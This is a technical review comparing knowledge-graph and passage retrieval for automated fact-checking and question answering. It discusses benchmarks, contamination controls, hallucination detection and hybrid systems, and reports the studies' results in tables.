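Zhu and colleagues had two annotators check each response for hallucinations, and a third expert settled disagreements. The responses came from three systems that search a graph (Readi, Think-on-Graph and StructGPT) on three sets of questions, and on average 29.65% contained a hallucination. The definition of hallucination is strict in one way, since a response with the right answer counts as hallucinated if one step of its reasoning is wrong. It also doesn't make clear how annotators should treat a true statement that the model remembered but the graph didn't contain.

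The hallucination detector LUCID records the attention from the response to each entity and relation in the retrieved graph, with one value per head and layer. It also records how similar each relation's name is to the question. A graph neural network then estimates the probability that the response contains a hallucination. Because LUCID needs attention weights, it can't check a model available only through a commercial API.

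Zhu and colleagues trained LUCID on Readi's responses to CWQ and compared it with 15 baselines on the nine combinations of system and question set. LUCID beat the best baseline in all nine on the paper's main measure, the average of accuracy, AUROC and correlation with the labels, but by only 0.008 to 0.022. Its AUROC ranged from 0.72 to 0.81, and in three of the nine a baseline's was higher.

A small lead can still be useful. In another experiment, Qwen2.5-7B answered every question, and the system sent the questions whose answers LUCID flagged as risky to the much larger Qwen3-235B. This captured 82% to 100% of the improvement from using the larger model for every question, at about 45% of the cost on average. Sending questions at random would probably have captured a little under half of the improvement. The experiment didn't include the other detectors, so some of them might have worked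 just as well.

### When the model already knows the answer

Even when a system reads its evidence correctly, a benchmark may give retrieval the credit for facts the model already knew. This is a form of *contamination*, the overlap between a benchmark and a model's training data. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Reasoning Do Retrieval-Augmented Models Add beyond LLMs?*, gave three models questions written in March 2024 and let them answer without retrieval:

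| Model and end of its training data | Films | Sports | Films, fast-changing facts | Sports, fast-changing facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-72B, June 2023 | 24.4% | 16.2% | 5.4% | 3.8% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, October 2023 | 34.3% | 23.8% | 15.6% | 11.6% |
| Qwen3-32B, mid-2024 | 43.9% | 32.7% | 22.3% | 27.4% |

The newer models are also better in other ways, so the dates may not explain the whole difference. But better reasoning can't easily explain a sevenfold rise on recent sports facts. If a paper tested an old retrieval method with Qwen2-72B and a new one with Qwen3-32B, it could report a gain of nearly 20 points on the film questions even if neither method retrieved anything useful.

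Comparing each system with the same model run without evidence avoids this error. However, contamination can then hide a real benefit of retrieval, because evidence can't improve an answer the model already gets right.

### HybridRAG-Bench

Lin and colleagues' solution, HybridRAG-Bench, is a program that builds new benchmarks from scientific papers published after the models' training data ends. A language model extracts a graph from the papers, and the program samples paths through it. The model then writes a question and answer from each path and its linked passages, and a check removes questions that this evidence can't answer. Human annotators reviewed 300 questions and judged 96% answerable and 92% of the answers correct.

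The three resulting sets cover artificial intelligence, governance and bioinformatics, with 2,869 questions in total. These are the results for Qwen2.5-72B:

| Evidence | AI | Governance | Bioinformatics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.1% | 27.8% | 22.8% |
| None, with step-by-step reasoning | 35.3% | 39.0% | 36.3% |
| One-hop triples | 22.7% | 21.9% | 25.2% |
| Passages | 50.4% | 41.0% | 52.2% |
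| Passages and one-hop triples | 50.6% | 47.5% | 57.2% |
| EvoReasoner, a multi-step search of graph and text | 71.3% | 66.9% | 73.3% |

The benchmark still needed a test without evidence, even though its documents were new. It includes counterfactual questions, which ask how a result would change if, say, a study had used another method. With step-by-step reasoning and no evidence, Qwen2.5-72B correctly answered 83% to 92% of these questions but only 18% to 26% of ordinary multi-hop questions.

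Counterfactual questions also explain why one-hop triples appear to reduce accuracy. With those triples in the prompt, the model often replied that it didn't know, and its accuracy on counterfactual questions in the AI set fell from 68% to 8%. Going by the paper's figures, one-hop triples raised accuracy on the other questions from about 21% to 25% in the AI set, from 19% to 26% in governance and from 21% to 27% in bioinformatics. For this model, the type of question matters more than noise from irrelevant triples, which Lin and colleagues give as the reason for the poor overall result.

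Like FactKG, the benchmark favours graphs, because every question starts from a path in the graph. EvoReasoner may have an extra advantage because it comes from the same earlier work as EvoKG, the tool that built the graphs.

### Controls for a fair test

A fact-checking experiment can separate reading from memory by changing the evidence while keeping the claim the same. Here is how this would work for the library claim, with a verifier told to judge only from the evidence:

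| Evidence | Correct verdict | What a wrong verdict might mean |
|---|---|---|
| None | Not enough information | The verifier used memory or clues in the claim's wording |
| The three needed triples | Supported | It misread or failed to join them |
| The same triples without Holm's birthplace | Not enough information | It filled the gap from memory or by guessing |
| The same triples, with her birthplace changed to Stockholm, Sweden | Refuted, if she was the only architect | It ignored the evidence |
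| The needed triples plus related facts | Supported | The extra facts distracted it |

This test works best with real claims, since a model can't remember facts about an invented architect. For the same reason, replacing real names with invented ones is another useful control.

*GRACE* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), which comes from a different group than ClaimPKG, applied similar changes to 4,028 multiple-choice questions over Wikidata. Each question has five versions of its graph: the original, one without a necessary triple, one with plausible wrong answers added, one with hubs added, and one with the correct answer replaced. "Insufficient information" is always one of the four options.

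When a necessary triple was missing, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B declined to answer only 55.4% of the time. Marking the triples that looked relevant helped when the graph supported an answer, but made the model less accurate when it didn't. Adding a separate estimate of whether the graph was sufficient raised the 55.4% to 67.9%, but the system then declined too often when the graph contained plausible wrong answers. A benchmark that used only the original graphs would have missed both effects.

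The prompt for the run without evidence also matters. When given no facts, Canedo's models scored 0.299 if they could use their own knowledge, but 0.035 if the prompt restricted them to the facts provided. He first compared a restricted run with triples to an unrestricted run without them, and the triples seemed to hurt performance on three- and four-hop questions. He retracted that finding after using the restricted prompt for both runs. The triples then helped on questions of up to three hops, and the four-hop result was inconclusive.

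But almost any retrieval looks good compared with a run where the model has no evidence and is told not to answer from memory. Researchers should report results both with and without that restriction. The restricted run tests whether the verifier follows its instructions, and the unrestricted run shows how much the graph adds to what the model already knows. The unrestricted comparison matters a great deal on FactKG, where models score around 70% from the claim alone. Researchers should also record the model's verdict in both runs before any validation rule changes it.

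## Graph retrieval and passage retrieval compared

A fair comparison of graphs and passages needs claims that favour neither source, but the usual benchmarks don't provide them. Kim and colleagues wrote FactKG's claims from DBpedia triples, so the graph has the evidence and a document may not. FEVER's annotators wrote theirs from Wikipedia's text, which contains many details that no graph records. For example, a FEVER-style claim might be that Ada Holm's father was a shipwright.

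The same bias shows up in question answering. *Improving Factuality in LLMs via Inference-Time Knowledge Graph Construction* (2025) compares passages from Wikipedia with Think-on-Graph, in which a language model explores a graph step by step. Llama-4-Scout answered the questions in both cases. These are its accuracy scores:

| Questions | Where the questions come from | No retrieval | Passages | Graph |
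|---|---|---|---|---|
| CWQ | The Freebase graph | 64.4% | 61.5% | 66.0% |
| HotpotQA | Wikipedia's text | 45.3% | 48.3% | 48.6% |
| SimpleQA | Facts that people looked up on the web | 11.7% | 16.6% | 10.7% |

Graph retrieval did better on questions written from a graph, and passage retrieval did better on facts from the web. In both cases, the weaker source did worse than no retrieval. A researcher could therefore make either source look better by choosing the benchmark.

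AVeriTeC's claims come from the news, so nobody wrote them to fit a source. But its annotators searched the web for evidence, which still gives passage retrieval an advantage over graph retrieval.

### Curated graphs and graphs made from the same documents

The comparison also depends on where the graph comes from. A *curated* graph, such as Wikidata or UMLS, exists independently of the documents that a passage system searches. DBpedia is similar, since software builds it mostly from the fact boxes that editors maintain in Wikipedia articles. If a curated graph beats passages, it may simply be because the graph contains facts the documents lack.

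A model builds an *extracted* graph by reading the documents and writing triples, as GPT-4 did for the small graphs in *DeLIVeR*. The triples contain at most what the documents state, so comparing the graph with passages from the same documents tests whether linking facts together helps. Extraction can also lose facts or get them wrong.

Pavlíček and colleagues describe two well-known systems of this kind. GraphRAG extracts a graph of entities, groups closely connected ones into communities and summarises each community. It is for questions about a whole collection, such as what its main themes are. HippoRAG uses its graph to find passages. It runs *personalised PageRank*, which imitates a random walk that keeps returning to the entities in the question, and scores each part of the graph by how often the walk visits it. For the library claim, the walk would start from the Riverside Library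 and Norway. Ada Holm and Bergen lie between them, so passages about both should rank well.

A verifier that uses HippoRAG reads ordinary text, so better results with HippoRAG would be evidence that a graph helps to find passages but wouldn't show that triples are better evidence than text.

### Identical evidence for 293 claims

Pavlíček and colleagues tested this second use of a graph. They took 100 claims from FEVER, 100 from AVeriTeC, and 93 from FEVER 2.0, a dataset of claims that people wrote to fool fact-checking systems. The verifier in every test was Qwen 3.5 with 9 billion parameters.

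The passage system, called *dense retrieval*, took the 40 passages whose embeddings were closest to the claim's. The graph-assisted system started with the same 40. It matched the claim's entities to a graph extracted from the collection, followed paths of up to two triples, and added at most 30 of the passages those triples came from. Both systems then used the reranking and the eight-passage limit described earlier.

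The two systems gave the verifier the same passages for all 293 claims. Both scored 81.0% on FEVER, 74.2% on FEVER 2.0 and 65.0% on AVeriTeC.

This tie is very weak evidence about graphs, because the collections were tiny. The FEVER collection had 46 passages and the FEVER 2.0 collection had 52, so the first 40 candidates included most of what the graph could add. Each AVeriTeC claim had its own collection of one to ten questions and answers from the annotators. Only one claim had more than eight, so the verifier could read everything for the other 99.

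Pavlíček and colleagues chose such small collections to make retrieval easy and study the errors that remained. They also ran passage systems on the full collections, which have 20.8 million passages from Wikipedia and 55.0 million from the web pages archived for the AVeriTeC claims. They didn't build a graph for either full collection, so they didn't test whether a graph could find evidence that the embeddings had missed.

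### Wrong verdicts on complete evidence

With the small collections, a single search that combined embeddings and word overlap led to 78 wrong verdicts. Of these, 62 were on claims with annotated evidence, and the verifier had received all of that evidence for 56 of them. A better retriever, with or without a graph, could not have corrected those 56 verdicts by finding more annotated evidence.

The most common error was to label a supported or refuted claim "not enough information". This happened with 34 claims, and as mentioned earlier, the verifier had complete evidence for 33 of them. In 15 cases the model itself declined to decide. In the other 18 it did decide, but a validation rule then overturned its verdict:

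| What went wrong | Claims |
|---|---|
| *A rule overturned the verdict* | *18* |
| A check on who said what, and when, withheld approval | 8 |
| The verdict contradicted the model's own reasoning | 5 |
| The verdict was right, but the model hadn't marked any one passage as fully supporting it | 3 |
| The model reported conflicting evidence without showing both sides | 2 |
| *The model declined to decide* | *15* |
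| It wanted an explicit statement, where annotators had accepted an inference | 5 |
| It didn't accept a claim's satirical or invented origin as a refutation | 4 |
| It didn't take a step such as dividing two numbers | 4 |
| It couldn't resolve an unusual phrase | 2 |

The split between 15 and 18 comes directly from the saved replies. The finer categories are less certain, because Claude proposed them and no human checked them independently.

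One FEVER claim is that Labor Day is "incapable of" honouring workers' contributions. The search found the sentence that says the holiday honours them, and the model concluded in its written reasoning that the claim was refuted, but it entered "supported" as its verdict. Because no passage supported the claim, a rule then changed the verdict to "not enough information". If the rule had based the verdict on the model's assessment of each passage, it would have been right in all five cases of this type.

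The most harmful rule was the check on who said what, which withheld ten verdicts, seven of them correct. Words on a list of reporting verbs trigger the check, and in one case it mistook the noun "states" for a verb in a claim that 35% of revenue goes to states in Nigeria. Together, the rules lowered accuracy on the AVeriTeC claims from 71% to 65%, just below the 66% that a system would get by always answering "refuted".

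A fact-checker that uses triples could have more trouble with such rules. In two of the three cases in the table's fourth row, two passages supported the claim only when combined, so neither passed the rule. None of the three library triples supports the claim about the library by itself, so the same rule would reject a correct verdict.

Other models have these problems too. Pavlíček and colleagues gave the same passages to ten models with up to 122 billion parameters, and each labelled between 17 and 82 of the 215 supported and refuted claims as "not enough information". The 9-billion-parameter model did this least often. They didn't check whether the passages in this test were complete, so some of those verdicts may have been reasonable.

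### What the full collections leave for a graph to fix

When the same system searched the full collections, its accuracy fell by 19.0 points on FEVER, 17.2 on FEVER 2.0 and 29.0 on AVeriTeC. This looks like a retrieval problem that a graph might solve, but on the Wikipedia claims it mostly isn't. Here are the correct verdicts for FEVER and FEVER 2.0 combined:

| Correct label | Small collections | Full Wikipedia |
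|---|---|---|
| Supported or refuted (128 claims) | 101 | 101 |
| Not enough information (65 claims) | 49 | 14 |

The search missed part of the evidence for 19 of the 128 supported and refuted claims, but the number of correct verdicts on those claims didn't change. Nearly all the loss came from claims that Wikipedia doesn't settle. The small collections had nothing on the subject of 39 of these 65 claims, so the verifier could easily see that it lacked evidence. With all of Wikipedia available, it found related passages and usually called the claim supported or refuted. (Pavlíček and colleagues didn't check whether any of these verdicts were justified.)

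A graph could easily have the same problem, since the triples around an entity may also be related to a claim without settling it. A graph system would help only if it could detect that the path it needs is missing.

AVeriTeC leaves more room for better retrieval. Of the 99 claims whose annotations cite web pages, 60 had at least one cited page missing from the collection, so no retriever could find all the cited pages. The other 39 claims had every cited page available, but the search returned all of them for only six. Pavlíček and colleagues write that this gap is where adding structure to the collection "would have to prove itself".

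Such a test would need many claims, because verdicts can change between runs even when the verifier's input stays the same. When Pavlíček and colleagues repeated the single search on the full collections, the verifier received an identical request for 292 of the 293 claims, yet 32 verdicts changed. Accuracy rose by four points on FEVER and two on AVeriTeC, and fell by five on FEVER 2.0. A four-point lead for a graph system on 100 claims could therefore come from this variation rather than from better retrieval.

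The study also tested a way to follow chains of facts through text, as a path search does in a graph. A controller planned up to four questions and used each answer in the next question. For example, it would find the library's architect before asking where she was born. With the small collections, this method scored 14 to 23 points below a single search and needed eight to ten model calls per claim. Many of its losses came from steps that the model failed to complete in the required format, which the study counted as errors even when the verifier reached a verdict. A larger model might do much better, but a graph still has an advantage because it already stores the links that the text system must work out.

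An agent that chose its own searches didn't close the gap either. On another 714 Wikipedia claims, it used nearly nine calls per claim and scored 1.5 points below the single search, a difference that could be due to chance.

### A graph built from AVeriTeC's web pages

Thomas and Mihailescu (2025), in *An Explainable KG-RAG-Based Approach to Evidence-Based Fake News Detection Using LLMs*, used HippoRAG 2 to build graphs from AVeriTeC's web pages for 100 claims. For each claim, a small Llama model extracted triples from about 1,000 documents. A second model then asked ten questions, one at a time, and for each one read the five documents that the graph search ranked highest. A third model gave the verdict.

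They compared the results with InFact, which won AVeriTeC's shared task in 2024, and with the task's baseline. The final score counts a verdict only if the system also found evidence close enough to the annotators':

| System | Match with annotators' questions | Match with questions and answers | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| InFact | 0.45 | 0.34 | 0.63 |
| Graph system | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
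| Baseline | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.11 |

The graph system found evidence of nearly the same quality as InFact's but got half the final score. Part of the reason may be the choice of claims. InFact's score comes from the full test set, where 62% of claims are refuted. Thomas and Mihailescu balanced their sample across the four verdicts, so about half of its claims were labelled "not enough evidence" or "conflicting evidence". Pavlíček and colleagues note that no system in the 2025 shared task scored above 0.1 on either label. A system that scored 0.1 on both could get at most 0.55 on the balanced sample, even if it judged all the supported and refuted claims correctly. InFact also used stronger models.

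The study doesn't compare the graph system with a passage system using the same models and claims, so it can't show whether the graph helped. It does show that using an extracted graph can be slow. Each claim took an average of 11.86 hours on the available hardware, or about 49 days for all 100. A graph of Wikipedia could serve many claims, but AVeriTeC gives each claim its own documents, so the system has to build a new graph every time.

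### Questions that need more hops

Passage retrieval should have the most trouble with claims such as the library one, where the evidence is spread over several documents. Pavlíček and colleagues cite three controlled comparisons that support this, all in question answering. Plain passage retrieval matched or beat graph methods on questions that needed one hop or a specific detail, while graph methods helped more on questions that needed several hops.

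The results in the first table also fit the pattern, since the graph did better than text passages on CWQ's multi-hop questions and worse on SimpleQA's single-fact questions. But the two benchmarks differ in where their questions come from as well as in the number of hops. HotpotQA helps separate these factors because its questions are multi-hop but come from text, and on it the graph and the passages performed almost equally well.

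A comparison can also favour one source by letting its search cover more material. In HybridRAG-Bench, Lin and colleagues searched the whole collection of papers for passages but took one-hop triples only from around the entities in the question. A difference in results between those two conditions could come from the scope of the search as well as from the kind of evidence.

### Two systems called GraphCheck

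Two papers from 2025 present different fact-checkers, both called GraphCheck. Neither uses an existing knowledge graph as evidence or directly compares graph retrieval with passage retrieval.

In the system by Jeon and Lee (2025), in *GraphCheck*, only the claim becomes a graph. For the library claim, GPT-4o might write:

- (ENT1) is an architect
- (ENT1) designed the Riverside Library
- (ENT1) was born in Norway

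The system searches Wikipedia for passages about the unnamed architect, and a smaller model, FLAN-T5-XL, fills in her name. The system then searches for each triple separately and checks it against the retrieved text. Once "(ENT1)" has become "Ada Holm", the third search should find the passage about her birth in Bergen, which a search with the original claim could easily miss. The claim never mentions a town, so the graph has no placeholder for Bergen, and the verifier still needs the fact that Bergen is in Norway, either from its training or from retrieved text.

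If a claim has two unnamed entities, one may be much easier to identify than the other, and misidentifying whichever comes first can make the search for the second fail. The system therefore tries up to five orders for identifying the entities and accepts the claim if it can confirm every triple using any one of them.

Jeon and Lee tested the system on HoVer, which labels each claim by the number of Wikipedia articles it needs (its "hops"). The scores are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two verdicts. In the last three columns, they added the correct articles to the search results:

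| Method | 2 hops | 3 hops | 4 hops | 2 hops, articles given | 3 hops, articles given | 4 hops, articles given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole claim checked at once | 72.6 | 61.7 | 59.6 | 76.0 | 67.2 | 61.3 |
| ProgramFC, which writes a plan of steps | 70.3 | 61.8 | 60.2 | 70.7 | 65.5 | 63.8 |
| GraphCheck | 74.1 | 67.7 | 64.8 | 78.6 | 73.8 | 72.6 |
| GraphCheck only when needed | 76.3 | 68.7 | 66.6 | 77.0 | 73.3 | 73.6 |

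GraphCheck scored 1.6 points higher than checking the whole claim at once on two-hop claims, and 5.2 points higher on four-hop claims. With the correct articles provided, the gain on four-hop claims grew to 11.3 points. So besides helping to find better passages, breaking the claim into triples helped the verifier, FLAN-T5-XL, use the passages it had. The gain might be smaller with a stronger verifier, since FLAN-T5-XL has only 3 billion parameters.

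ProgramFC is a fairer comparison than the whole-claim method, which had no help from GPT-4o, because ProgramFC and GraphCheck both used GPT-4o to break up the claim. GraphCheck still beat ProgramFC by 3.8 to 5.9 points in the ordinary setting. Trying several orders helped most on the hardest claims, adding 5.6 points on four-hop claims compared with 1.1 on two-hop claims.

On EX-FEVER, another set of multi-hop claims, GraphCheck instead did worse than the whole-claim method, scoring 76.6 against 81.0 on two-hop claims and 69.9 against 73.0 on three-hop claims. Jeon and Lee suggest that EX-FEVER's claims closely copy the wording of the articles, so a search with the original claim already works well. The wording of the claims seems to matter as much as the number of hops.

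In the last row of the table, the system builds a graph only if FLAN-T5-XL classifies the passages found with the original claim as insufficient. The system used the graph method for 60% of HoVer's two-hop claims and 88% of its four-hop claims. On EX-FEVER, this check raised the scores to 81.1 and 76.0.

### Adding a graph to a document the model already has

The other system, *GraphCheck* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025), starts with a claim and the document to check it against, so it does no retrieval. A language model extracts one graph from the claim and another from the document. A small graph neural network turns both graphs into vectors, and the verifier takes these vectors and the original text as input.

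Chen and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, which gives both verdicts equal weight, on seven datasets. Llama 3.3 70B averaged 65.3% with the text alone. Adding the extracted triples to the prompt as text raised this only to 66.4%, while adding them as vectors raised it to 71.1%.

Some of the larger gain may come from learning the task rather than from the graph. Chen and colleagues trained the graph network on labelled fact-checking examples from a dataset of 14,000, while Llama with text alone had no such training. Training the same number of extra vectors without a graph would help separate the two effects.

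Extraction can also lose details the verifier needs. In one example, the claim is that organisers cancelled a US college entrance exam, scheduled for a Saturday in South Korea and Hong Kong, after finding evidence of cheating. Llama 3 8B's triples from the news report left out the day and the reason, and the system wrongly rejected the claim. With triples from three larger models, the system reached the right verdict because it could still read the text, even though some of these triples also left out the day.

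Chen and colleagues also adapted GraphRAG to the same datasets. GPT-4o read the triples that GraphRAG retrieved, and its results can be set against those of GPT-4o reading the document itself:

| Dataset | Average document length | GPT-4o with the document | GPT-4o with GraphRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | 500 | 66.8% | 60.4% |
| ExpertQA | 432 | 58.3% | 60.7% |
| SummEval | 359 | 76.3% | 68.2% |
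| AggreFact-XSum | 324 | 76.4% | 70.0% |
| SciFact | 249 | 83.2% | 88.2% |
| PubHealth | 77 | 67.0% | 74.2% |
| COVID-Fact | 72 | 62.6% | 72.7% |
| Average | | 70.1% | 70.6% |

The averages are almost the same, but GraphRAG did worse on the three sets of news summaries and better on the three medical sets. This is surprising if graphs are supposed to help with long documents, because the medical texts are the shortest. The summaries contain longer claims, and extraction may have lost some of their details.

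A more serious problem with this test is that Chen and colleagues put the triples from the claim into the same graph as the triples from the document. If the claim says that paracetamol is safe in any amount, GraphRAG could retrieve that same statement as evidence for the claim. The scores therefore don't measure how well GraphRAG would do with the document's triples alone.

### Graph tools for reading Wikipedia

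In *Reducing Hallucinations in Complex Question Answering using Simple Graph-based Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, a workshop paper from the database conference VLDB, Wedge, Stutter and colleagues (2026) report a large benefit from adding a graph to passage search. They tested question answering with 510 difficult questions about Wikipedia, such as which battles were fought in the first three Anglo-Dutch Wars and who won each one.

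Their graph mostly describes documents instead of facts. It links each article to its sections, each section to its paragraphs, and each paragraph to the articles it mentions. GPT-5.4 answered the questions with three sets of tools, and its instructions were to reply "unknown" if it couldn't find the answer. The table shows the median of three runs:

| Tools | Fully correct | Wrong or incomplete | Unknown |
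|---|---|---|---|
| Passage search | 58 | 84 | 363 |
| Passage search and graph tools | 142 | 191 | 177 |
| None | 174 | 301 | 35 |

The graph tools mainly led GPT-5.4 to attempt far more questions. The number of correct answers more than doubled, but so did the number of wrong or incomplete ones. Of the answers it attempted, 41% were fully correct with passage search alone and 43% with the graph tools.

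According to the paper's abstract, graph tools "can halve the number of hallucinated answers". The baseline for that claim is no retrieval, and the counts in the table show a drop of 37%. The graph tools produced more hallucinated answers than passage search. Passage search scores higher if an incomplete answer counts as wrong (−31 against −49), but the graph tools score higher if it earns half a point (63 against 35).

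GPT-5.4 got the most correct answers with no tools, presumably because it had learned much of Wikipedia in training. Retrieval would matter more on private documents.

It's also doubtful that links between facts made the difference. GPT-5.4 never used the tool for finding the shortest path between two articles, and it rarely looked at an article's neighbours. It mostly searched for article titles, read the section headings and fact boxes, and then opened selected sections. With passage search alone, it could only retrieve paragraphs that matched a query. A system could offer the same reading tools without a knowledge graph, but Wedge and colleagues didn't test the tools separately. Neo4j, a graph database company, funded their work.

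The extra tools raised median token use only slightly in this setting, from about 41,700 per question to 45,700. In an early trial, GPT-5.4 read many whole articles and used substantially more tokens, so Wedge and colleagues added instructions on how to use the tools efficiently.

### When the claim is already a triple

Some fact-checkers have to check a knowledge graph itself. The claim is then a triple, such as (Ada Holm, birthPlace, Bergen). Documents can serve as independent evidence for it, but they may express the fact in quite different words.

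Heo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *AgentKGV*, address this with a model that rewrites the triple as a search query. It can search for the subject alone, add the relation or the object, or reword the relation, so that "written by" becomes "author". If the results are inconclusive, it tries another query, for up to eight rounds. It can also answer from memory if it is confident.

They tested the system on T-REx, which matches Wikidata triples with Wikipedia text, and on a graph that software had built for a Korean company. For T-REx, they made each false triple by swapping in a similar object that occurs with the same relation, much like FactKG's swapped entities. The errors in the Korean graph are real ones, which human annotators identified. All the methods used Qwen2.5-7B, and the scores are macro-F1:

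| Method | T-REx, relations rare in training | T-REx, relations not in training | Korean company graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 0.656 | 0.658 | 0.483 |
| One search | 0.777 | 0.791 | 0.392 |
| IRCoT, which alternates searching and reasoning | 0.834 | 0.828 | 0.511 |
| AgentKGV without training | 0.832 | 0.847 | 0.541 |
| AgentKGV with training | 0.871 | 0.863 | 0.608 |

On T-REx, a single search improved the score by at least 12 points on a 100-point scale. Documents can therefore be good evidence for triples, although T-REx is a favourable test for them because each true triple comes with text that is supposed to state it. Training made AgentKGV search more selectively. On the rare relations, it used an average of 1.6 searches per triple, compared with 5.4 for IRCoT.

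On the Korean graph, a single search gave worse results than no search. The score with one search was 0.392, below the 0.43 that a system would get by calling every triple true. The F1 score for true triples fell from 0.591 to 0.391, while the F1 score for false triples rose slightly, from 0.375 to 0.394. The cause is uncertain because the two tests differ in language, subject and search method, and the Korean set has only 451 triples.

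This would happen if the search often found nothing useful and the model took that as a sign that the triple was false. AgentKGV allows only two verdicts, true and false, and Heo and colleagues count a reply with no valid verdict as "false". A missing passage can therefore count against a true claim, just as a missing triple can.

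## Systems that combine graph and text evidence

A graph and a document collection have different gaps, so many recent fact-checkers use both. There are three common designs, and they differ mainly in what makes the system turn to text:

| Design | When the system reads text | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Graph first | Only if the graph doesn't settle the claim | A wrong verdict from the graph ends the check |
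| Merged | Always | The verifier has to sort through irrelevant material from both sources |
| Agent | When the model decides that it needs text | The model may stop searching too early |

Unlike the graph-first design, MedRAGChecker's gate starts with a text score and uses the graph to change it only in certain cases.

### Graph first, then the web

Kolli, Rosenbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Fact-Checking that Integrates Knowledge Graphs, Large Language Models*, built a simple version of the graph-first design:

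1. An entity linker matches the names in the claim to Wikidata and then to DBpedia.
2. The system collects every triple within one hop of those entities, and a small ranking model keeps the five most relevant to the claim.
3. GPT-4o mini reads the five triples and chooses supported, refuted or not enough information.
4. If it chooses supported or refuted, the system stops. Otherwise, GPT-4o mini rewrites the claim as three to five web searches.
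5. The ranking model keeps the five best search snippets, and a verifier gives the final verdict.

In one example, the system checked the claim that Eric Trump's father is banned from ever becoming president. DBpedia's triples didn't provide enough evidence to judge it, so the system searched the web, found a news report describing Donald Trump as the president-elect, and refuted the claim.

They tested the system on 1,000 FEVER claims, all labelled supported or refuted. In the first four rows, GPT-4o mini made every judgement:

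| Evidence | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.826 | 0.790 | 0.801 |
| Graph only | 0.944 | 0.734 | 0.826 |
| Web only | 0.912 | 0.908 | 0.909 |
| Graph, then web | 0.920 | 0.916 | 0.917 |
| Graph, then web, with DeBERTa reading the snippets | 0.930 | 0.926 | 0.927 |
| Graph, then web, with GPT-4.1 mini throughout | 0.932 | 0.931 | 0.931 |

(DeBERTa is a much smaller model, trained to judge whether one text follows from another.)

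With GPT-4o mini, checking the graph before searching the web raised F1 by only 0.008 over the web alone, which is about eight claims in a thousand and could be due to chance. The gain was larger when DeBERTa read the snippets, from 0.895 to 0.927. The clearer benefit is fewer web searches. The version with DeBERTa searched the web for only about 23% of claims, at three to five searches each, which averages about one search per claim across all claims.

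The "graph only" result also depends partly on text. DBpedia stores the opening of each Wikipedia article as a value called an *abstract*, and the system treats it like any other triple. In another of the paper's examples, the only evidence for a claim about the series *Black Mirror* is its abstract. FEVER's evidence comes from the same openings, so an abstract will often contain the sentence that settles the claim, and a graph without abstracts would probably do worse.

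### A wrong verdict that never reaches the web

The rule for switching to web search works well when the graph search doesn't find the needed evidence. For the original library claim, a one-hop search misses Ada Holm's birthplace, so GPT-4o mini should answer "not enough information". The web search may then find the birthplace.

The system can wrongly accept a false version of the claim, that the architect was born in *Sweden*, if the linker picks a library of the same name in another city. If that library's abstract mentions its Swedish-born architect, GPT-4o mini has evidence that seems to confirm the claim. It answers "supported", and the system stops without running a web search that might have found Holm's birthplace.

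The published precision and recall for the graph alone imply that it gave a verdict on about 78% of claims and a wrong verdict on about 4% of all claims. The full system with DeBERTa got 7.4% of claims wrong, so roughly half of its errors were probably graph verdicts that the system never checked against the web.

The prompt for the graph stage is meant to limit this. It allows "supported" only if a triple matches the claim exactly, and "refuted" only if a triple clearly contradicts it, for example by using the word "not". DBpedia rarely records what is not true, so a model that followed this rule strictly would send most false claims to web search. This would require more searches but avoid treating a missing triple as a refutation.

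At the web stage, the prompt for GPT-4o mini allows only "supported" and "refuted", so the model has to choose one even when the web evidence doesn't settle the claim. Kolli and colleagues acknowledge that the system has no proper way to report missing evidence. When they included FEVER's third label, accuracy fell to 70.2%.

They argue that many of FEVER's "not enough information" labels are inappropriate, because the web often has enough evidence to settle the claim. To test this, they took 150 such claims for which the system had found evidence and showed that evidence to two graduate students. For over 70% of the claims, at least one student considered the evidence sufficient.

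This is weaker support than it sounds, because the sample included only claims for which the system had already found something, and one favourable opinion out of two was enough to count. The students also saw the system's verdict, and their agreement was modest (a kappa of 0.385, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). FEVER's labels were never meant to cover the whole web. The study shows that a web search can settle some of these claims, but it doesn't justify leaving all of them out of the main test, since a fact-checker in daily use will be given some claims that nothing can settle.

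The system's F1 on FactKG was only 0.774, although that dataset's claims come from DBpedia. The one-hop search and five-triple limit probably lowered the score.

### Merging triples and passages

A system that always retrieves both kinds of evidence doesn't need a switching rule. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *IMRRF*, describe one that works like this:

1. A word-overlap search (BM25) retrieves Wikipedia passages for the claim.
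2. GPT-3.5 Turbo picks out the claim's entities and follows triples from them in Wikidata for up to two rounds, keeping at most three triples per entity in each round. It can stop early if it judges that the triples are enough.
3. GPT-4o summarises the passages and the chosen paths together, leaving out whatever doesn't bear on the claim.
4. GPT-4o then writes three more pieces of evidence from its own memory.
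5. A verifier, either FLAN-T5-XL or GPT-4o, reads the summary and the extra evidence and decides whether the claim is supported or refuted.

The paper's main example shows why graph and text evidence can work better together. The claim is that the Kentucky Department of Corrections has its headquarters along the Kentucky River. The text passages place the headquarters in a building in Frankfort but don't mention the river, and a verifier that read only the passages wrongly refuted the claim. Wikidata supplies the missing link between Frankfort and the river.

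Li, Li and colleagues added the parts of the system step by step, with FLAN-T5-XL as the verifier. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on FEVEROUS and on HoVer's two-, three- and four-hop claims:

| Change | FEVEROUS | 2 hops | 3 hops | 4 hops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add graph paths to the passages, with no summary | +0.4 | +1.3 | −2.4 | −0.8 |
| Add graph paths before summarising | +1.1 | +3.3 | +0.4 | +0.1 |
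| Add evidence from GPT-4o's memory to the summary | +4.9 | +0.5 | +4.1 | +2.5 |

The graph paths made verdicts worse on the harder claims without a summary, but improved them on every set with one. The gain on four-hop claims was only about one claim in 1,039. For three-hop claims, a chart in the paper implies a gain of 2.4 points instead of 0.4. These results are some of the most direct evidence from fact-checking itself that irrelevant graph facts can harm a verifier and that filtering helps, though a stronger verifier than FLAN-T5-XL might handle the unfiltered paths better.

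Most of the improvement on three of the four sets came from GPT-4o's memory, which is neither graph nor text evidence. Both datasets come from Wikipedia, and GPT-4o was probably trained on many of the articles. No experiment removes only the graph from the full system, so the results can't show whether the graph still helps once GPT-4o has added information from memory.

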